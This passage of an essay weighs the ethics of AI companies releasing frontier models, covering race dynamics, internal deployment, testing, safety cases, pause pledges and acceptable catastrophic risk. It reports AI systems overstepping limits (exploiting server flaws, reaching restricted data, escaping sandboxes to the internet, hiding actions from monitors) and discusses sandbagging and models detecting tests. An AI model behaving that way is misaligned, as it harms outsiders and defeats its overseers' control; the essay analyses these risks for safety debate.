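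Rivals may also react to a release by speeding up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to set off a race. This was just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Amodei thinks the delay hurt Anthropic commercially.

The pressure also shows in Anthropic's revenue growth, which fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions, together with discounts, cost the company about $600 million in revenue growth between the two quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may have forced these reductions. thezvi blames the slowdown largely on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's and others', and expects a newer model,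 Claude Opus 5.5, to reverse it. If that's right, rivals' releases took business from Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by releasing a stronger model.

The same blogger reads Anthropic's prospectus as a warning to investors that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop", meaning get AI systems to improve AI systems. This hurts the case for release more than a price war would, because it suggests that competition is pushing companies towards the kind of system critics fear. How much would change if one company left the race is a separate question, but each company that stays and sells a better model gives the others a reason to hurry.

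### Effects in the other direction

Defenders of release can argue that it also lowers the danger. The revenue pays for safety research as well as training, and that research needs strong models because weak ones don't have some of the problems that matter. For example, researchers couldn't study how a model deceives its monitors until someone had built a model capable of doing it.

That is an argument for building strong models. It favours releasing them only if release gives access to people who would otherwise have none. To some extent it does, since outside researchers can probe a hosted model, and AI Frontiers points out that auditors with the weights can look for hidden failures that the model's maker missed or kept quiet about. Someone could believe that open-weight models will get people killed by making weapons easier to build, and still think that the safety research they allow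 lowers the chance of extinction enough to outweigh those deaths. But a company could give vetted researchers deep access to a model without selling it to anybody, so only the benefits that depend on a public release count in favour of one.

Release can also warn people. METR gives the example of image generators that can produce convincing photographs of any scene. Knowing that such models exist lets people treat pictures with suitable distrust instead of being easily fooled. Smaller harms from released models might similarly prompt companies and governments to fix weaknesses before a stronger model exploits them. But much of this warning may not require release. The most alarming warning of 2026, the Hugging Face intrusion, came from unreleased models. It was hard to hide because the victim was another company, but a similar failure contained within OpenAI's own network might have stayed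 secret.

Releasing a model may also help society prepare for later ones. Banks and hospitals learn to live with AI systems by using them, and software companies can use a strong model to find flaws in their own code before attackers do. They can do little of this if only the model's maker can use it. In June 2026 Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Slow institutions need to start early, which favours release. But if releasing this year's model makes next year's arrive sooner, they have less time to catch up.

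A more speculative defence is that early releases make progress gradual. If nobody had scaled up language models until the 2030s, chips would have been much cheaper by then, and capabilities might have risen in a year or two instead of over a decade. One objection is that the boom in AI products drew enormous investment into chips, which would have improved more slowly without it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which effect is larger.

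### An example with invented numbers

These effects are easier to compare if we measure them all in months of lost preparation. Suppose each extra year of preparation before the dangerous system arrives lowers the eventual risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and releasing a certain model brings that system forward by two months through money, imitation and hurry combined. The release then adds 2 × 1/6, or about 0.33 percentage points, to the risk. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that is roughly 27 million expected deaths, even if the model never hurts anyone directly.

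Now suppose the release also helps safety research. If it leads to findings that would otherwise have taken two months of preparation, the two effects cancel out. If the findings would have taken three months, the release lowers the risk by about 0.17 points.

If a release brings a dangerous system two months closer, preparation has to go faster to make up the lost time. A system that would have been five years away arrives in 58 months, so preparation has to go about 3.4% faster over the whole period. For a system that would have been two years away, 22 months are left, and preparation has to go about 9% faster. So a release that has this effect is harder to justify the closer the dangerous system is.

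Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the figure of 2 points a year holds only if people use the time. A release might bring the system forward by two days, or not at all. Even two days would add about 0.011 points, or nearly 900,000 deaths in expectation, but two days' worth of safety research would cancel that. Higher stakes magnify both effects equally, so we can't tell from the stakes which effect is larger.

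The evidence leans somewhat towards the critics. Companies' own accounts and statements support the claim that selling models speeds up the development of the next ones, and a company could get much of the offsetting benefit by giving researchers access without releasing the model publicly. This is a judgement about likelihoods, and it could be overturned by a major safety technique that exists only because companies released their models.

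### Keeping the model inside the company

A company might accept all this and stop releasing its best models but keep training and using them itself. People at both Anthropic and OpenAI have debated this option. It would end misuse by customers and eventually cost the company revenue, but it could leave most of the danger in place.

METR explained in its January 2025 post that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company has used it. Cars and toys, by contrast, mainly endanger the people who use them, so it makes sense to test them before sale. Thieves may steal the AI model's weights, or employees may misuse the model while hardly anyone else knows what it can do. Even during training, the model may also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. METR added that training is much harder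 to reverse than a hosted release. A company can end the risks from selling or using a model by stopping, but without strong security somebody can steal the weights for as long as they exist.

At the time this was mostly a forecast. By late 2026 there were real cases, including the Hugging Face intrusion. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder ones. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and these incidents are far less serious than extinction. But they affected outsiders, and refusing to sell Claude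 would not have prevented them.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The first remark is convenient for a company that makes its money by selling models, since it makes holding one back look less useful. It is also a concession, because it means Anthropic can't answer fears about a dangerous model merely by promising not to release it.

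Internal deployment also helps build the next model. In September, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to Financial Express. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI-assisted research could push capabilities ahead of the matching safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. A company that kept its best model to itself would still have this help, and might pull ahead of rivals who could no longer copy the model. The public would see only its weaker models. METR objected to such secrecy because it exposes people to a risk they don't know about.

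Pachocki also wants checks before release. He proposes that developers test their safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough, by the time anyone first uses the model, and that they agree on common limits to development. He tracks progress by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it hasn't seen, so lower scores are better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the logarithm of this measure, and OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8, according to Free Press Journal. It had not been obvious beforehand that they would appear at that level.

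Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the raw scores aren't comparable between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their scores and would make them look closer to any limit than they are. Developers could correct for that by scoring whole passages instead of pieces. The objection doesn't affect Pachocki's reason for checking early, which is that dangerous abilities can appear before a company decides whether to sell the model.

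A critic may answer that stopping release would eventually stop training too, because nobody will keep paying to train models that no one can buy. This is plausible for a company with no other income, but a company with Anthropic's reserves could continue for years. Keeping the models in-house also might not end the income. Mills reports that some people want the strongest models to stay inside the companies, which could still sell products for business, science and mathematics. Critics who think the danger comes mainly from training and internal deployment would do better to object to those directly.

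## Whether it is enough to stop later

A company can accept that its releases bring dangerous systems closer and still defend the releases. It can argue that today's models can't kill everyone, so it may keep selling them as long as it stops before one that could. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies on a version of this defence. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, because he thinks the odds depend on how carefully companies build. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

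The defence works only if the company can recognise the last safe model and is both willing and able to stop there. Similarly, someone who plans to drive home from a party can reasonably have a first drink if he will notice when he nears the limit, will then want to stop, and can turn down a host who keeps refilling his glass. But drinking makes all three harder. Selling models may have a similar effect on a company, because it takes on investors, staff and contracts that depend on the next model.

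Modest doubts about each condition add up. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of recognising the last safe model, an 80% chance of wanting to stop if it does, and an 80% chance of managing to stop if it wants to. Its chance of stopping in time is then only about 51%.

The company also needs to find out that a model is unsafe early enough to stop. Training and internal deployment can be dangerous too, so the company may have to predict before training that a model would be unsafe.

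### Recognising the last safe model

Companies try to recognise dangerous models mainly by testing them. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes the procedure that OpenAI adopted in 2023, which is similar to those of its main competitors. Testers rate a model from Low to Critical on its abilities in hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. The highest of the four ratings becomes the overall rating, which determines what the company's rules allow it to do with the model. Häggström grants that no model released under such rules had caused a society-wide disaster, but he thinks this is mostly because no model had yet been capable enough to seriously challenge the tests.

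One of his objections is that testers can try only a finite number of situations. If a company runs a million tests and sees no dangerous behaviour, it can be 95% confident only that the model behaves dangerously less than about three times in a million, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If customers use the model a billion times a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use, and Häggström notes that people kept finding new abilities in frontier models for months after release. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may discover some capabilities only after deployment, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model. It is acceptable to discover most faults after release, but not one that kills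 everyone.

Models may also deceive their testers, for instance by sandbagging (pretending to be less capable than they are). Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, that safe models always pass the tests, and that dangerous ones pass a tenth of the time. A pass then cuts the chance of danger from 10% to about 1%. But if every dangerous model can spot a test and behave well until it ends, the chance stays at 10% after a pass. When OpenAI updated its procedure in 2025, it listed sandbagging among the abilities it was not yet testing for, which Häggström regards as close to an admission that the approach doesn't work. The problem has probably grown since, and Pachocki expects methods of auditing alignment to degrade further as models become more aware of being evaluated or trained, according to Free Press Journal.

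Häggström's remaining objection is that testing exposes a company's own staff to the model. A company ought to know whether a model is dangerously good at manipulation before anyone talks to it, but can find out only by having someone do so. The Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test, showed that testing can expose outsiders too.

Häggström goes too far in concluding that testing is "strictly speaking, useless". He argues that it is circular, because the results are trustworthy only if the model is already known to be honest. But companies build a series of models, and the results for one too weak to deceive anybody are good evidence about a successor that is only slightly stronger. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings instead of relying on its behaviour.

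But this reply works only if each step is small, and some recent steps have been large. OpenAI had given its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year when, after one upgrade, the models began answering long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki expects more abilities to appear in the next range of perplexity scores. He says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A company can't easily recognise the last safe model if it doesn't know which ability will make the next one unsafe. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023 in *Core Views on AI Safety*, writing that signs that AI safety was close to unsolvable might be "sudden and hard to spot", and that the company should act as though the problem might be that hard unless it had enough evidence otherwise.

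### Demanding a safety case

The best reply to Häggström is to require a company to produce a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and to hold the system back if it can't. A lack of bad test results would no longer be enough to justify release. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a claim such as "the crew can survive a gas leak", divides it into smaller claims about alarms, valves and escape routes, and gives evidence for each.

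*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make: that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its controls would prevent one, that it can be trusted despite its abilities, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The defence of today's releases rests mainly on the first. As models get stronger, a company has to rely more on controls and then on trust, and it should stop when it can no longer make any of these arguments convincingly.

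A company that follows this rule doesn't need to locate the exact point at which models become deadly. If it can't rule out that a model is sandbagging, that counts against release. The rule would also have disallowed reasoning that Häggström finds in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, added that understanding these risks needed further research, and released it anyway. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and a safety case is one way to do that.

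It is hard to write a good rule for when to stop if the rule depends on safety controls, because their failures may be linked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of escaping its isolated environment and a 10% chance of hiding the escape from the monitors. If these failures are independent, the chance of an undetected escape is 1%. If one flaw causes both, it could be as high as 10%. OpenAI looked for such flaws in the autumn of 2026 by setting teams of agents to break out of its systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their isolated environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. OpenAI said it had found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden them from its monitors. But the safety groups METR and Redwood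 Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

People can also write a safety case to justify something they have already decided to do. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people responsible for it assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe. An AI company could likewise assume that its next model is safe because its earlier releases did no harm.

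The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suspects that companies could game any required risk report. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also says that Amodei asserts without explanation that Anthropic can build AI safely and would notice if it couldn't. Mowshowitz asks for a much better safety case. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could check one, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let them in with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are getting less than that, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

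### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company that recognises a dangerous model still has to be willing to stop. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outran the safeguards the policy required. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

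The pledge lasted 29 months, and Anthropic removed it before the kind of emergency it was meant for had arisen. This is serious evidence against the stop-later defence, because the defence relies on the public trusting a company's future decision, and here a company changed its mind before the time came to decide. It doesn't show that Anthropic would go on with a model its leaders believed would kill everyone. The company has also accepted some delays since then. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

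Amodei's newer promise covers less than the 2023 pledge, which applied when safeguards weren't ready, and so when a risk was unsolved. In November 2026 he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. Taken literally, that covers only an unavoidable risk. A developer can believe that safe AI is possible and still know that its current model isn't safe. Amodei may well have meant more than this, since he also says in the essay that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers will hold a model back when something looks wrong. But he made the promise in a parenthesis and gave no test for when it would apply.

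### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). For two weeks it did none of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for hacking. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests.

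In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped again, this time suspending both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, after tightening its security.

During that second pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is the best evidence for the stop-later defence, because a company gave up the release of a finished product after finding it unsafe. It also counts against the view that AI companies will ship anything they can sell.

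But an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and one that hacks strangers can get its maker taken to court. OpenAI's commercial interests therefore roughly matched the public's interest in safety. A company's willingness to stop would be tested more if customers loved a model and the only evidence against it were an argument about what it might do. OpenAI also stopped in response to visible failures, which a deceptive model might avoid.

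OpenAI continued the series after shelving one model. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the figures Pachocki published in November include GPT-6.2 and another internal model that scores better still. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. They show that OpenAI can stop for a few weeks to repair its security, but give little evidence about whether it would stop for as long as alignment research might take.

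### Promises that depend on everyone else

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a slowdown because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and they are improving faster because AI is helping to build its successors. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. If he is right, developers who plan to stop later could have to stop in 2027.

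Amodei proposed pacing AI development, however, not stopping it. By "pacing" he means that training continues while companies take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders confirm that they have. His plan has three steps: evaluators inside every company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei thinks some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support, but that they should start setting standards together without waiting for new laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, endorsed the call for pacing but doubted that research would slow. He thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead,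 according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would still leave the dangers of deploying models inside the companies.

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This may be just legal caution, but it is a reason not to count on Anthropic slowing down alone.

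In his November essay, Amodei instead calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and include broader measures to pace development. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone. The answer would show how much of Amodei's resistance comes from fear of rivals and how much from thinking a pause is unnecessary.

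Pachocki's essay comes closer to specifying when to stop. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the proposal, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Fixing a limit in advance is a sensible answer to weak willpower, because developers would commit to stopping before they were tempted to continue.

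Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also hasn't chosen a milestone or said who would verify that a company had reached it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Perplexity might be the wrong thing to limit, too. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Models became far more capable over that period through training done after pretraining, which the score doesn't measure. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to account for it, and he hasn't specified them.

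Microsoft has at least made the idea look practical by publishing a score for one of its own models on OpenAI's test data. The score, 0.819, is close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If companies can compare their models this way, they could in principle agree on where to stop. But Amodei and Pachocki both describe what their companies would do if others did it too. Someone who defends this month's release by saying the company will stop later needs to know what it will do if the others refuse.

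### Whether a company could stop

Even a company willing to stop might not be able to afford it. The New Republic reports that Anthropic can't cancel most of its agreements to buy computing capacity. One set of contracts, with Musk's SpaceXAI, is due to cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

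But Anthropic's reserves of roughly $132 billion would pay for the SpaceXAI contracts for about three and a half years, even without income from the models already on sale. The company could also use the spare computers for safety research or perhaps rent them out.

Anthropic's shareholders couldn't easily overrule a decision to stop. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. This structure does less to restrain founders who want to continue, because, on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, they and the employees can together overrule the trust. So at Anthropic, at least, the founders' unwillingness to stop would be a bigger obstacle than shareholders'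 opposition.

### Professor Procrastinate

Suppose a company could stop later but probably wouldn't. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone in that position may start. The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best person for the job, to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review, and he is able to do so. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone else, who will write a decent review.

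Jackson and Pargetter say that Procrastinate ought to decline. They are actualists, which means they judge an option by what the person would actually do after taking it. Possibilists say he ought to accept, because they judge an option by the best course of action it makes possible, and the best thing he can do is accept and write.

A company considering a release has similar options. Suppose that releasing now and stopping in time is worth 10 on some scale, holding back is worth 0, and releasing now and failing to stop is worth −100. A possibilist will say that the company may release, provided that it then stops. An actualist who is unsure what the company will do has to weigh each outcome by its probability. Releasing has a positive expected value only if the company is more than about 91% likely to stop. With the 51% chance from the earlier example, the expected value is about −44. If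 failing to stop is worth −1,000, the company has to be more than 99% likely to stop. The companies' record so far doesn't support either level of confidence.

Possibilists object that actualism lets people benefit from their own faults, as Procrastinate does when his laziness gets him out of a chore. Similarly, a company could argue that it should release a model because it would otherwise secretly use the model to build something worse. If that prediction were true, actualism would favour the release, even though the company could choose not to build the worse thing. Critics who welcome the actualist answer about stopping later have to accept that the same reasoning can excuse a release.

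Possibilism has the more alarming consequences. If Procrastinate follows its advice and then doesn't write the review, the book goes unreviewed, but if the company follows it and then fails to stop, everyone may die. A possibilist can say that the company did wrong later, when it carried on, but that doesn't help the people it killed. Many possibilists would soften the advice by adding a conditional duty to decline the review if Procrastinate is not going to write it. Similarly, an AI company that isn't going to stop ought not to start. With this addition, the two views recommend much the same thing in practice.

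The analogy also treats the company as one person. Procrastinate can't excuse himself by saying he won't write the review, because writing it is up to him. But the people who release a model in 2026 may not be the ones who decide whether to stop in 2030. For example, Anthropic's founders lose their controlling share, after a transition period, if fewer than three of them remain in the group that holds it. Today's executives don't control what their successors will do, and even a possibilist treats other people's choices as facts to predict. So executives who expect to have left by 2030 can't justify a release by saying their successors could stop.

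Douglas Portmore has defended a position between these two views, on which people should count only the future acts they can secure by what they intend now. If no resolution Procrastinate could make today would get the review written, accepting the review and writing it isn't a real option for him. An AI company can't secure a future stop with a policy it is free to rewrite, as Anthropic rewrote its own. It could do so more reliably by giving someone outside the company the legal power to block its next model.

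## How much catastrophic risk is too much

Any action carries some risk of catastrophe. Häggström points out that crossing a street might start a chain of events that ends in global disaster, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He thinks the chance is higher than one in a million trillion trillion, and he wouldn't object to an AI model with a risk that small. A critic who calls a release too dangerous therefore needs a standard for how much risk is too much.

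### Counting expected deaths

One such standard is expected value. Häggström supposes that a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected death toll is then 8,000, which he considers an awful lot for a single product.

But an expected-value calculation also includes the lives a model saves. If this model helped doctors save 10,000 people, the same standard would favour releasing it, and a product with hundreds of millions of users might well save that many. If the chance of extinction is one in a hundred, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and it is much harder to imagine a release that saves so many people.

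Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 seriously, but he won't condemn a release on it alone, because it multiplies a tiny probability by a vast harm. Blaise Pascal argued similarly in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. Under this kind of reasoning, whoever tells the most extravagant story wins. Suppose a stranger says you must hand over your wallet or he will use magic to kill a trillion trillion people in another galaxy. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do it, the expected death toll from keeping your wallet is a trillion. You should still keep it, but decision theorists haven't agreed on a rule that explains why and also takes real but unlikely disasters seriously.

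Counting future generations makes the expected loss larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. Some of his larger estimates assume that humanity spreads to other galaxies or that people live on as software. On those estimates, even a risk of one in a million trillion trillion means an expected loss of trillions of lives. Häggström now considers future people an impractical detour in this debate, since AI might kill everyone now alive within a few years.

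Critics are alarmed by odds that are not tiny, so nobody has to solve Pascal's problem before worrying about Hubinger's 10%. But the problem does apply to a single release that adds very little to that total, which is another reason to judge a whole run of releases together.

### A limit of 2%

Another approach is to set the highest acceptable probability in advance. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

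Häggström describes the 2% as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson wouldn't halt AI development. The original bargain was more attractive because it guaranteed the answers, whereas an AI company can offer only a chance of them. A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2% was the risk he would tolerate, not a forecast. But he also forecast a roughly 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

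Even before he considered AI, Aaronson had put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. Dangers like these are a problem for any fixed limit on the risk from AI alone. If an AI system carried a 3% risk of extinction but removed a 10% risk from other causes, a 2% limit would forbid it even though it would make everyone safer.

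Häggström's own objection is that limiting the risk of each release does not limit the total risk. If every release may carry a 2% risk and the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving 34 releases is 0.98^34, or about 50%. Four companies that each released three models a year would reach 34 releases in under three years. To keep the total risk of those releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

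The risks of different releases are probably not independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that today's training methods produce models that turn on people, and a 98% chance that they never do. The total risk then stays at 2%, however many models companies release. But each frontier model is more capable than the last, and methods that were safe for weaker models may fail for stronger ones, so each release adds some risk. The total for 34 releases should therefore be between 2% and 50%. A company that keeps to its own 2% limit can't control this total, because its competitors' releases add to it too.

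### What engineers tolerate

Safety regulators already set limits for more familiar dangers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a risk as intolerable if it gives a member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. For workers, who get more of the benefit, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Below about 1 in a million, the regulator asks for little more. Between these limits, a company may continue only if it has made the risk as low as is reasonably practicable, which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth.

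Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year, about 100 times the British regulator's annual limit for the public. A company can reply that his estimate covers the whole industry, but a single release that added even a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of extinction would give each of us a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of it, ten times that annual limit.

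These limits mainly protect individuals, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The Executive suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about a one in 800 billion chance per year. No one could show that any powerful technology meets that standard, and the Executive's rule was never meant for human extinction. The comparison therefore doesn't provide a workable limit for AI, though it does show that 10% is far outside what engineers accept.

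The rule about reasonable safeguards is more useful, because it applies even when people dispute the exact risk. The British government values preventing one death at roughly £2 million. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, worth about £16 billion. This again multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous harm, so nobody should take the figure too literally. But even at a hundredth of that value, few AI companies could claim to have bought every reasonable safeguard.

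Engineers can also show that they meet a risk limit. Airliner regulations require that failures likely to destroy the aircraft be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per hour of flight. Test flights can't practically confirm a rate that low, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate the chance that enough of them fail together. AI developers can't do the same calculation for a model's goals, because they have no list of parts with known failure rates.

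This is much of what Samin meant by asking readers to imagine deploying aircraft or nuclear technology the way companies deploy AI. A commenter in the LessWrong thread replied that people built buildings and bridges for centuries without formal methods for predicting collapse. The builders did their best with what they had, and few people now call them unethical. The commenter thought AI companies were in a similar position because they apply the best safety methods available.

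The reply is right that professional ethics can't demand knowledge that nobody has. But a medieval mason could copy arches that had stood for hundreds of years, and if his bridge fell, it killed the people on it and other masons could learn from the collapse. When builders went well beyond past experience, their ignorance was a reason for extra caution. In 1907 the Quebec Bridge, which was to have the longest cantilever span in the world, collapsed during construction and killed 75 workers. The designers had underestimated its weight, and work continued after people on site noticed steel members bending. A royal commission blamed two engineers' errors of judgement. It also found that the profession knew too little about large steel columns to build such a bridge economically, though it could have built a safe one with more steel.

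For AI, the equivalent of more steel might be stronger isolation, longer testing or smaller steps between models. Engineering ethics therefore supports Samin's complaint that companies are going too fast. It gives less support to his conclusion that they should stop releasing models, unless no amount of extra care would be enough.

### The Trinity test

Scientists have faced a possible risk to the whole planet at least once before. While designing the first atomic bomb, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might set off a reaction that would burn the entire atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is supposed to have set a limit of about three in a million, above which he would not have gone ahead.

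The story comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later denied that there was ever such a probability, because the calculations showed that the reaction was impossible. So it isn't clear that anyone used Compton's limit. But it is about 7,000 times stricter than Aaronson's. Given the world's population at the time, it would have allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths, close to the figure that troubles Häggström.

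Häggström is more interested in how sure the scientists were. Three of them concluded that the atmosphere was very unlikely to ignite, but ended their report by writing that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experimental foundations made further work "highly desirable". He thinks the project went ahead without resolving that doubt. The written report dates from 1946, a year after the test, so nobody could have read this version beforehand. But if the three scientists still wanted more work after a bomb had exploded without igniting the atmosphere, they had presumably wanted it before the test too.

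A later test showed why such doubts matter. Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of the American hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo expected a blast of 6 megatons in 1954 and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

When a calculation gives a very low risk, most of the remaining danger may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong. Suppose physicists find that ignition is impossible, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of ignition if they have. The overall risk is then 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's limit. To meet a limit that low, people need to be extremely sure of their reasoning. The Trinity physicists had a theory of the reaction they feared. AI companies have no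 comparable theory of power-seeking in models, so they couldn't honestly claim a risk of three in a million for a model capable of seeking power, even if the true risk were zero.

### Preparing for the worst

If nobody can show whether a release meets a limit, critics can appeal to precaution instead. The crudest version of the precautionary principle, avoiding any act that could end in disaster, would rule out nearly everything. The economist John Harsanyi described a New Yorker who is offered a much better job in Chicago. Someone who always prepared for the worst would turn it down because the plane there might crash.

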